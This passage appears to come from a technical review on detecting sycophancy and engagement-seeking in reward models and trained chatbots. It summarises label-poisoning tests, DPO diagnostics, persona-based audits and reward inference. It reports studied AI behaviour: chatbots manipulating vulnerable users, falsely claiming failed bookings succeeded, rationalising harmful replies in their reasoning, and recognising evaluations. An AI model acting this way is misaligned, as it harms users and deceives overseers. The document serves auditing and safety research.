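Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, rewarded the user's mistake on nearly a third of the questions it otherwise scored correctly. A reward model can therefore have a good average benchmark score and still be strongly biased towards agreeing with the user.

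All five models also penalised hedging. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the same kind of hedge to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Their scores also depended on an answer's position in a list and, weakly, on how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models.

Developers can overcorrect a known bias, as the length results show. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school maths problems with correct answers of about 170 or 480 words. The older DeBERTa model favoured the longer correct answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove this preference, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

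Some of these biases were easy to reduce. The researchers averaged each reward model's activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before scoring. This reduced the bias against hedging in all the models, and similar corrections reduced the length bias and some of the position bias. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points, from 70.1%.

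The same method worked less well for sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement made the models less likely to favour wrong suggestions, but it also made them less likely to favour right ones or had other drawbacks. This difference seems reasonable, since a hedge is only a few words, whereas telling good agreement from bad requires knowing the answer.

Most of these tests used questions with checkable answers, so they say little about personal advice, where much of the concern about validation lies.

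### Reading safety features with a sparse autoencoder

Looking inside the reward model can suggest which property caused a score. Shi and colleagues trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained a sparse autoencoder, SAFER, to rewrite their activations as 16,384 features. For each feature they compared its total activity in winning responses, $h^+$, with that in losing ones, $h^-$:

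$$s=\frac{h^+-h^-}{h^++h^-+C}$$

The constant $C$ stops rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then read examples of the features with the largest differences and rated each feature's relevance to safety. The team kept 32 features, including one that is active when a response refuses to give out personal data and another that is active in insults.

Adding up these features gives each preference pair a safety score. A strongly negative score marks a pair for inspection because the winning response looks less safe than the losing one. In one such pair, the winning response began to explain how to use someone's personal information without getting caught, while the losing one advised against it.

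In the poisoning tests, reversing the labels on a selected 0.5% of the pairs lowered the smaller model's RewardBench safety score from 92.3 to 83.1 but barely changed its chat score, which went from 89.4 to 89.1. With 5% reversed, the safety score was 71.8 and the chat score was no worse than before. When a random 5% were reversed instead, the safety score was 92.8. A standard safety benchmark would therefore reveal the targeted change.

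The denoising tests were less impressive. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised the smaller model's result from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0 and 94.3. The smaller model's result also varied by more than a point depending on what share of pairs was removed at random, so some of the gain may be chance.

There is some evidence that the features affect the scores. When Shi's team multiplied one refusal-related feature by five, the scores of winning responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. But the team chose which labels to reverse and never tested whether SAFER could find labels that someone else had poisoned. An attacker's labels would also influence the reward model from which SAFER learns its features.

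### Warning signs during training

The reward almost always rises during training, because training optimises it. The warning sign is a rising reward together with a fall in some measure that training doesn't use.

A training run by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, shows why the choice of measure matters. They trained a model of 3 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. At the strongest setting:

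- Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended.
- The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%.
- Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success.

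Sycophancy didn't change significantly in that run, but developers who penalise length may want to track it. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could favour endorsement.

Human comparisons between each saved checkpoint and the reference policy are also useful. Detecting a fall in the win rate from 50% to 45% takes about 780 comparisons. However, if the new raters share the original raters' taste for flattery, a model that becomes more flattering will win more often. Measures of accuracy, or of how users fare, catch this better. Wellbeing takes longer to measure, so the developer can test a few of the saved checkpoints with volunteers before release.

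Growing disagreement among reward models is another warning sign. The developer trains several reward models on different samples of the preference data and has them all score the policy's latest responses. The models should agree most on responses like those in their training data, so a widening spread suggests that the policy is producing responses they can't score reliably. Because reward models use different scales, the developer should standardise the scores and compare the gaps between responses to the same prompt. Including some responses from the reference policy also helps, because reward models can appear to disagree more just because the new responses are nearly identical.

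Agreement among reward models is weak evidence that the reward signal is sound. All five reward models in Fein's study scored confident wrong answers above hedged ones, so an ensemble of them would have rewarded a policy for becoming overconfident. Ensembles are better at detecting unfamiliar responses than at detecting biases their members share.

### What replaces these checks under DPO

Before DPO training, the closest substitute for these tests is to train an ordinary reward model on the same preference pairs and test it, although it may generalise differently from the policy. A short DPO run on part of the data is a more direct test.

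Once training begins, the tester can run paired tests on the implicit reward. The gap between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]$$

The two responses should be about the same length, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens.

Under DPO, the reward gap can favour the better of two answers even when training has made that answer less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of a correction from −42 to −50 and that of a flattering answer from −43 to −60. The gap is 0.1 × (17 − 8) = 0.9 in favour of the correction, but the correction is about 3,000 times less likely than before. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may be better or worse than either. It is therefore especially important under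 DPO to sample from each checkpoint and measure the same properties as in a best-of-n trial.

### Responses that only the trained policy writes

Any test on a fixed set of responses faces the objection that training will change what the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove a version of this objection for corrections that remove one bias from a reward model. Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, and a developer removes the length term. After training, quality improves if the policy's longer answers are usually worse and falls if they are usually better. Confidence may also shift, depending on how it varies with length in the policy's own responses.

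Responses in a fixed test set don't have to follow either pattern. The proof describes four reference policies for which the same correction succeeds, succeeds with a side effect, shifts the bias elsewhere, or only lowers quality. Every test-set score is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

Published corrections have run into this problem. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a length correction by Huang and colleagues that had reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a pooled set of responses. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. With one reward model, best-of-n accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works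 on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such side effects.

Paired tests can still reveal faults in a reward model, but the objection limits what a pass can establish. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the policy's responses with and without the correction is enough to tell the four outcomes apart, for both RLHF and DPO. This requires a measure of true quality and covers only the side effects that the tester thought to track. They recommend best-of-n or a short training run with at least two unrelated reference policies, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

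Trial runs can still miss rare responses. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of nonsense once in 100,000 responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2.0 higher than anything else. A best-of-64 trial on 1,000 prompts has about an even chance of producing no examples. Yet with $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training would multiply the odds of the nonsense by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, and the policy would produce almost nothing else. Real training might never sample the nonsense, but a long run has many more chances than the trial. Developers can reduce the risk by reading the highest-scoring responses at each checkpoint and collecting new human labels on any kind of response missing from the original preference data.

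## Testing the trained model's behaviour

Training on approval can produce a model that treats a small group of users badly and everyone else well, even if no one planted a trigger. Testers therefore have to decide which users' conversations to imitate, as well as which questions to ask.

### Misbehaviour aimed at vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used language models to play the users and rate the replies. The conversations covered four situations, had 128,000 different openings and lasted one or two turns.

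| Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Taking the action and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
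| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Because thumbs ratings don't come in pairs, the team used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only responses marked good or bad. They collected conversations with the current model, trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising. The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had rarely shown most of them. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned them too.

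At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations. The team then made most users independent and sensible in their ratings, and left a vulnerable minority who were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It picked up on cues in each user's background, and the effect persisted when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

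Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour learned in training. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 paper and a common test of toxic language. Even when all the simulated users had rewarded bad behaviour, the scores were often the same as before training. When only 2% of them had, there was no difference at all. Adding publicly available safety data to the training mix, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

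The team also tried filtering the training data by having GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto the harmful ones before training. The variants included giving it a written set of principles, using a five-point scale of harm, and training the model against the vetoed conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no variant was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

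A filter of this kind rewards whatever pleases the user and gets past the judge. In the booking and risky-action conversations, the judge often missed the subtler manipulation. In the therapy-style and political ones, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned the behaviour from borderline cases that the judge had passed.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been reliable either. The researchers took a model trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable and asked it to reason before replying, which it had not done during training. Its reasoning nearly always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, even if that meant misreading what the user had said.

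All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the risky-action setup was unrealistic. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead real annotators about whether answers were correct. The Williams experiment is strongest as evidence that training on user approval can produce selective harm and that ordinary tests can miss it. It gives no estimate of how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

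### Why random sampling is inefficient

If the model misbehaves with a share $q$ of users, a random sample of $n$ users has a 95% chance of including at least one of them when

$$1-(1-q)^n \ge 0.95, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

For a vulnerable group of 2%, that takes 149 users. If the model misbehaves with only half of the group, $q$ falls to 1% and the number rises to 299.

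Even then, the tester's sample may contain just one bad conversation, and judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge catches every bad conversation but also flags 2% of good ones. Among random users, it would flag 2% of conversations with a clean model and about 3% with the misbehaving one. The tester would need about 4,000 users per model to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart at the 5% significance level.

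Testers can do much better by writing vulnerable personas. If a model misbehaves with half of them, the same judge would flag 51% of its conversations with vulnerable personas and 2% of those with otherwise identical personas who are not vulnerable. Fifteen personas of each type are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing ten kinds of vulnerability together requires a stricter significance threshold and about 25 matched pairs for each kind, or about 500 conversations in all.

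If a model behaves well with 59 different personas of one kind, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate with such personas is below 5%. Running one persona 59 times would give much weaker evidence, because the model may not react to that persona's particular wording.

Testers may write the wrong personas, because the model might respond to a cue nobody thought to include, such as an unusual writing style or a mention of an earlier conversation. Developers can start with the groups in their own data whose approval didn't match how much they benefited. They can also test on prompts like those used in training, which Williams and colleagues consider important because other prompts may not contain the cues the model learned to respond to. Outsiders usually have neither the data nor the training prompts, so they should vary the cues widely and keep a small random sample to look for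 unexpected behaviour.

### Building the test set

**Opposite opinions.** To measure whether a model follows the user's opinion, a tester can ask the same question on behalf of people who hold opposite views. For a claim $c$, the swing is

$$W = P(\text{endorse } c \mid \text{user believes } c) - P(\text{endorse } c \mid \text{user rejects } c).$$

Suppose one model endorses a policy 70% of the time whoever is asking, while another endorses it 70% of the time with supporters of the policy and 30% with opponents. A test with only supporters would give both models the same score. Testing with both groups would show a difference of 40 percentage points between supporters and opponents for the second model and none for the first.

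*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also recommends questions with known answers, checks for the effect of order, and separate scores for agreement, correctness and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy). The wording of prompts needs to vary too, because *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the phrasing of a user's message affects sycophancy. It is also useful to vary whose idea the model is judging. Syco-Bench, a test suite described in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), measures whether a model favours an idea when it belongs to the user, and whether it sides with the user against a friend.

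**Conversations that should end.** Opinion tests can fail to detect an engagement-maximising reward, because a model can disagree with people and still keep them talking. The test set should include requests whose best answer ends the conversation. A user might ask for the date of an event, say goodnight, or decide to take a problem to a friend or doctor. The grader checks whether the reply gives the whole answer at once, adds a teaser or needless question, or discourages the person from leaving. Some follow-up questions are useful, so the set also needs requests that a good assistant couldn't answer without asking one.

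This group also includes cases where a booking has failed or a file is unavailable. The honest reply is short and disappointing, so a model trained on immediate approval may learn to avoid it.

Tests of how the model responds to signs of vulnerability or dependence should use matched personas that differ in one relevant detail. For example, two people might both ask whether to skip a family dinner, but only one mentions talking to the chatbot every night instead of seeing anyone. A good assistant may answer them differently, perhaps by encouraging the isolated person to go. A difference counts as a failure only if it works against the user, for example if the model more warmly supports the isolated person's staying home to talk to it.

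**Long conversations.** Some failures appear only after the user has pushed back. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who sent five messages, adapting each one to the assistant's last reply. Of the sycophancy failures that their judge identified, 94% came after the first reply. With a fixed script, the tester can't follow up on a weak or evasive answer, but the test is easier to repeat and allows simple measures, such as the number of turns before a model changes its position and the number of times it switches (*No Matter Who You Are*, 2026).

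Five exchanges are still far fewer than a user would have over months of daily use. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* points out that every reply in a harmful sequence can pass a check that examines one reply at a time. An assistant with memory may also store a flattering conclusion and rely on it in later sessions. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for sycophancy in personal agents that keep user profiles and memories.

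Running the same tests on a checkpoint from before preference training shows whether a behaviour grew during that training. The comparison can mislead if the test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer. If preference training also improved the model's knowledge, it may now answer harder questions correctly but with less certainty, and so abandon its answers more often. It is safer to use only the questions that both checkpoints answer correctly, and to subtract from each checkpoint's result the rate at which it changes its answer after a neutral follow-up.

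An earlier checkpoint can also help choose the test questions. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) identified the fifth of its test items on which the final Tülu-3 70B model gave way most under pressure. Of the items selected with that model's own DPO checkpoint, 90% were in this group, compared with 50% of those selected with a related model from the same base and an expected 20% of items chosen at random.

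### How current models perform

The *FIGS* benchmark covers eight models, including several of the leading models of September 2026. It has 390 scenarios that test for sycophancy, meaning that the model gives way or flatters without good reason, and 110 that test whether the model acknowledges the user's feelings and choices accurately. With an ordinary system prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios, GPT-6 Astra 27.4% and Grok 4.6 26.2%. About a third of the failures across all the models were serious, and the rest involved something like a single unjustified clause. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends, and least common in those about science and technology.

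The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often the models flatter people in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidate scenarios for each slot and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. That model was also one of the eight tested, so its 42.3% failure rate is probably too high relative to the others.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate chatbot transcripts for flattery and agreement on nine-point scales. Both ratings were on the sycophantic side on average across 30 tasks, but the paper found no substantial increase in sycophancy over time. For manipulative design more generally, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark that found chatbots' replies contain "dark patterns", which are designs that steer users against their own interests.

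Developers publish related tests in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. Language models grade the replies, mainly on whether they break OpenAI's policies. A reply that encourages an unhealthy attachment should fail, but one that mildly flatters the user or tries to prolong the chat could pass. A good score therefore doesn't rule out that the model was trained to maximise engagement.

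OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and adversarial testing, and applies more consistent limits for users under 18. On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the card's alignment section that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider evidence of evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model recognises when someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for persona tests, because an implausible persona may reveal the test.

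Results also depend on how a developer deploys a model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the problem. Anyone using the same model without that prompt may still see the regression. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, but that some of its replies about reducing harm were too long and detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A tester should record the exact version, system prompt and safeguards with each result.

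Published tests may also become less useful as developers optimise for them. *SWAY* (2026), which proposes another sycophancy measure, warns that models tuned to score well may learn to disagree or hedge all the time. Keeping some questions private helps, as does including cases where the user is right.

### What judge models get wrong

Judge models tend to mistake warmth for sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies so that they first showed the writer had listened. A standard set of social-sycophancy measures then flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. A judge like that would rate a model as more sycophantic after it learned to disagree kindly.

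Mistaking a harmful reply for a safe one is more dangerous than the reverse. According to *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026), AI evaluators often take empathy or fluency as evidence that a reply is safe. But a gentle reply can still reinforce someone's belief that things are hopeless, or their habit of avoiding what frightens them.

*FIGS* tries to avoid both errors by scoring the content of a reply separately from its treatment of the person. To judge sycophancy, the grader finds the sentence that most favours what the user wants to hear, then checks whether deleting it would change the recommendation. To judge acknowledgement, it checks whether the reply would still address this particular person without the warm words. On transcripts held out for a final check, the judge agreed with human graders at 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for acknowledgement, on a scale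 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human graders agreed with one another at about 0.6, measured on a different set. People also find these distinctions difficult, so their grades are not a firm standard for the judge to match.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes another approach, a test called SycoDrift that labels each user claim in advance for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is. The grader can then treat agreement with a sound claim differently from agreement with a false one.

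Grading errors linked to style can also create a false difference between two checkpoints. If preference training makes a model warmer, a judge that mistakes warmth for sycophancy will report more sycophancy even if the advice hasn't changed. People should therefore grade a sample of responses from each checkpoint, without knowing which is which, and use those grades to compare the judge's error rates on the two.

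### Other causes of the same behaviour

A model that flatters its users may have learned to do so before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training. The table gives their sycophancy scores (%) before and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
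| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Instruction tuning had a much larger effect on the self-image test, raising OLMo's score from 52.9% to 83.9%. OLMo's agreement with users' opinions also rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after preference training, during the final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where few auditors would look for the cause of flattery.

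Other evidence is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models by Hong and colleagues in which alignment tuning amplified sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues' analysis predicts that whether sycophancy rises or falls will depend on the preference data, which fits both results. Sycophancy that appears early in training may still come partly from human preferences, since developers often use existing chatbots to write instruction-tuning examples, and those chatbots may have learned flattery from their own preference training. The three model families used published preference data, so we can't tell from them how much sycophancy a reward based on clicks would add.

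System prompts can have even larger effects. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritise accuracy, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to properly acknowledge the user rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy failures to 24.9% without the rise in acknowledgement failures. Prompts can also make a model more sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used them to create four personas that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic, and benchmark scores mostly followed the intended order.

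Even if a chatbot targets vulnerable people, that doesn't prove that training rewarded it for doing so. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* considers businesses that give a chatbot a hidden goal that works against their own customers. Someone testing such a chatbot from outside can't easily tell whether its behaviour comes from the model or from the business's instructions. The paper cites a finding that third-party chatbot plugins run on more than 10,000 websites, many of them for customer service.

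Testing the model without its system prompt, and then testing the checkpoint from before preference training, can rule out some of these explanations. If a behaviour appears only after preference training and persists without the prompt, the preference stage is the likely source. But the reward might have come from clicks, from raters who sincerely liked flattery, or from raters told to favour engaging replies. All three could train the same behaviour, and even a model's exact response probabilities may be compatible with more than one reward. Needless attempts to prolong conversations would suggest that the reward favoured engagement, but that reward could have come from clicks or from instructed raters.

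In a July 2026 proposal, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk try to separate one of these causes, stressed raters, from the others. They make five predictions, set effect-size thresholds for a first audit and describe a pilot study on public models. Testing some of the predictions would require companies' private data. Their proposed sign of stressed raters is a style they call "survival level emotional authenticity", which they define by wording, conversational behaviour, the organisation of the text and safety features.

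Nobody has yet shown that graders can measure this style consistently, or that labels from stressed raters produce it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim to infer any particular model's training history. A company could get the same style by writing emotional examples for instruction tuning. A more convincing test would have the same raters label the same pairs when rested and after a long, distressing shift, then train two otherwise identical models on the two sets of labels. If blind graders couldn't tell the models apart, finding the style in a commercial chatbot wouldn't be evidence that its raters were stressed.

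## Inferring the reward from a trained model

An auditor who finds that a model flatters its users may want to know which reward trained it to do so. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning: it starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. This would help outsiders, who can seldom examine the labels or the reward model.

### Inverting the ideal policy

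In theory, the reward is unusually easy to infer after RLHF, because an auditor can use the formula behind DPO. It gives the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give the response. If training raised the probability of one response by a larger factor than another response to the same prompt, the first has the higher reward.

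The calculation also works for whole categories of response. In the earlier example, training raised agreement with a false premise from 40% to 83%. The log-odds of agreement rose from −0.4 to 1.6, a change of 2.0, and the reward gap is β times that change. Agreeing responses therefore scored 0.2 higher than correcting ones if β was 0.1, or 1.0 higher if β was 0.5. Both combinations produce the same policy, so behaviour alone does not determine the scale of the reward. The scale would matter if the developer trained again from the same reference policy with β at 0.05. A gap of 0.2 would then multiply the odds of agreement by 55, and a gap of 1.0 by nearly 500 million.

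The inversion assumes that training reached the ideal policy, that the auditor knows the reference policy and β, and that the evidence covers every response that matters. The table shows what the auditor would infer in several situations where the true β is 0.1 and the true average gap is 0.2.

| Situation | Agreement before and after | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 40% → 83% | 0.20 |
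| The auditor thinks β is 0.5 | 40% → 83% | 1.00 |
| Training stopped early | 40% → 60% | 0.08 |
| The auditor uses an older checkpoint as the reference | 20% → 83% | 0.30 |
| The best corrections outscore nearly all agreeing answers | 40% → 26% | −0.06 |

It is easy to use the older checkpoint by mistake if a developer has released only the base model and the finished one, since instruction tuning can also make a model more flattering. The last row uses the earlier example in which scores varied more among corrections than among agreeing answers. The negative figure correctly describes how the reward changed the policy, but it has the wrong sign as an estimate of the average gap.

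Sampling can also miss responses that training has made much more likely but that remain rare. Suppose training makes a manipulative reply 100 times more likely, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. With β at 0.1, that implies a reward advantage of about 0.46, more than twice the agreement gap. But an auditor who draws 200 replies from the trained model has an 82% chance of seeing no examples of it.

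Access to token probabilities helps, because the auditor can write a manipulative reply and compare its probability under the two models. But reinforcement learning scores only the responses the policy generates during training. If the policy never generated the auditor's reply, the ratio of the two probabilities shows how training generalised, which may be quite different from how the reward model would have scored the reply.

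If a developer trains on several rewards at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the inversion recovers only their weighted sum, so it doesn't show which reward favoured flattery.

The prompt-only term can also hide an engagement signal. For example, a reward might add 1.0 to every reply after the user's third message, whatever the reply says. This bonus cancels when the auditor compares two replies to the same message, and it is harmless if training optimises each reply separately. But if training optimises whole conversations, the policy can collect more bonuses by ending its early replies with a teaser. The inversion would then give teasers a high reward, although the developer never rewarded them directly. To interpret the result, the auditor needs to know whether training optimised single replies or whole conversations.

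### Why behaviour doesn't determine the reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that behaves optimally, and characterised every reward that would make its behaviour optimal. The agent moves between states, and its actions determine the probability of reaching each new state. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the condition for an agent that takes action $a_1$ in every state:

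$$\sum_{s'}P_{sa_1}(s')\,V(s')\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}P_{sa}(s')\,V(s') \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Here $P_{sa}(s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The condition requires the observed action to lead to a future at least as good, on average, as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition, because both sides are zero, so it is compatible with any behaviour. Doubling a reward that satisfies the condition gives another reward that satisfies it.

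An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action that is. An RLHF policy reveals more about the reward, because its probabilities show how strongly the reward favours one response over another.

Both approaches assume that the agent is good at pursuing its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Even someone who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could not work out the reward, because for any reward there is some planner that would produce that behaviour. Three explanations are always available:

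- The person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it.
- The person wants the opposite, and always chooses the worst action.

Watching the person in more situations doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant could do when acting for the person without knowing their reward. Whatever the assistant does, under some possible reward it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

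Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, because absurd explanations such as the three above are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation takes only a short extra instruction, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original. Their argument depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as one. They conclude that inferring a person's reward requires assumptions about what people value or how they reason, and that these assumptions can't come from observation.

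For a language model, the training process acts as the planner, and the auditor may know a good deal about it. Without that knowledge, a flattering model could result from a reward for flattery and competent training, or from a reward for candour and a bug that reversed the sign of every score. The auditor could distinguish these by reading the training code and logs, but not by collecting more samples of the model's behaviour.

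Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what each kind of data could reveal even if it were unlimited. They group together all the rewards that would produce the same data. One way to move between rewards that make the same behaviour optimal is potential shaping, an older technique that changes the reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

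$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

$\Phi$ gives each state a value, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose $\Phi$ is 1 while a user is absorbed in a conversation and 0 before and after, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The new reward adds 0.9 when the user becomes absorbed, subtracts 0.1 for each further turn they stay absorbed, and subtracts 1 when they stop. If the user becomes absorbed, stays absorbed for one further turn and then stops, the discounted total is 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.81, which is zero. The new reward encourages the same behaviour as the reward without these additions, though an auditor who recovered it might be alarmed by the 0.9 added for capturing the user's attention.

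Skalse and colleagues also prove that if data leaves the reward ambiguous, anything computed from that data leaves it at least as ambiguous. No analysis of two models' responses can therefore help an auditor distinguish rewards that would have produced the same responses.

### Two rewards that differ only on untested prompts

Potential shaping makes a harmless reward look suspicious. It is more worrying when a harmful reward looks harmless, which can happen if it agrees with a harmless reward on all the training data. The scores below are invented.

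| Prompt | Better response | Worse response | Scores for "help the user" | Scores for "keep the user returning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: fix my program | Working fix | Broken fix | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Training: explain this tax form | Clear explanation | Muddled explanation | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Training: my order is late | Polite reply | Rude reply | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Untested: should I call a friend or keep talking to you? | Suggests calling | Offers to keep talking | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
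| Untested: goodnight | Says goodnight | Raises a tempting new topic | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |

The two rewards produce the same labels and the same ideal policy on the three training prompts, so the inversion would return the same answer for both, even with millions more coding questions.

The auditor needs prompts on which the rewards differ. Suppose the training data had included the question about calling a friend, β was 0.5, and the reference policy gave the two responses equally often. The model would suggest calling the friend 88% of the time after ideal training on "help the user", and 12% of the time after ideal training on "keep the user returning". The majority answer among five samples would identify the right reward about 99% of the time.

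If training never included such prompts, the model's reply shows only how it generalised from the coding questions, tax forms and late orders. A model trained to keep users returning might still suggest calling the friend, because nothing in its training taught it not to.

### The training reward and what the model learned

The reward that a developer used is different from a goal that the model pursues. The inversion can make the two easier to confuse, because it produces a reward for almost any two models. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to imitate French text. The model becomes more likely to answer in French, so the inversion assigns a high reward to French, even though the developer never used a reward and the model needn't have any goal concerning the language.

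Even when a developer does use a reward, the model may learn something narrower. A reward for return visits might teach a model to end every reply with a question because such replies scored well. A model that had learned the goal of bringing users back would probably behave more flexibly. If a user said closing questions made them want to leave, it would stop asking them, whereas a model with only the habit might continue. If a user said they were about to close their account, a model with the goal might try to talk them out of it. A tester can vary such details and see whether the behaviour changes in ways that would serve the goal.

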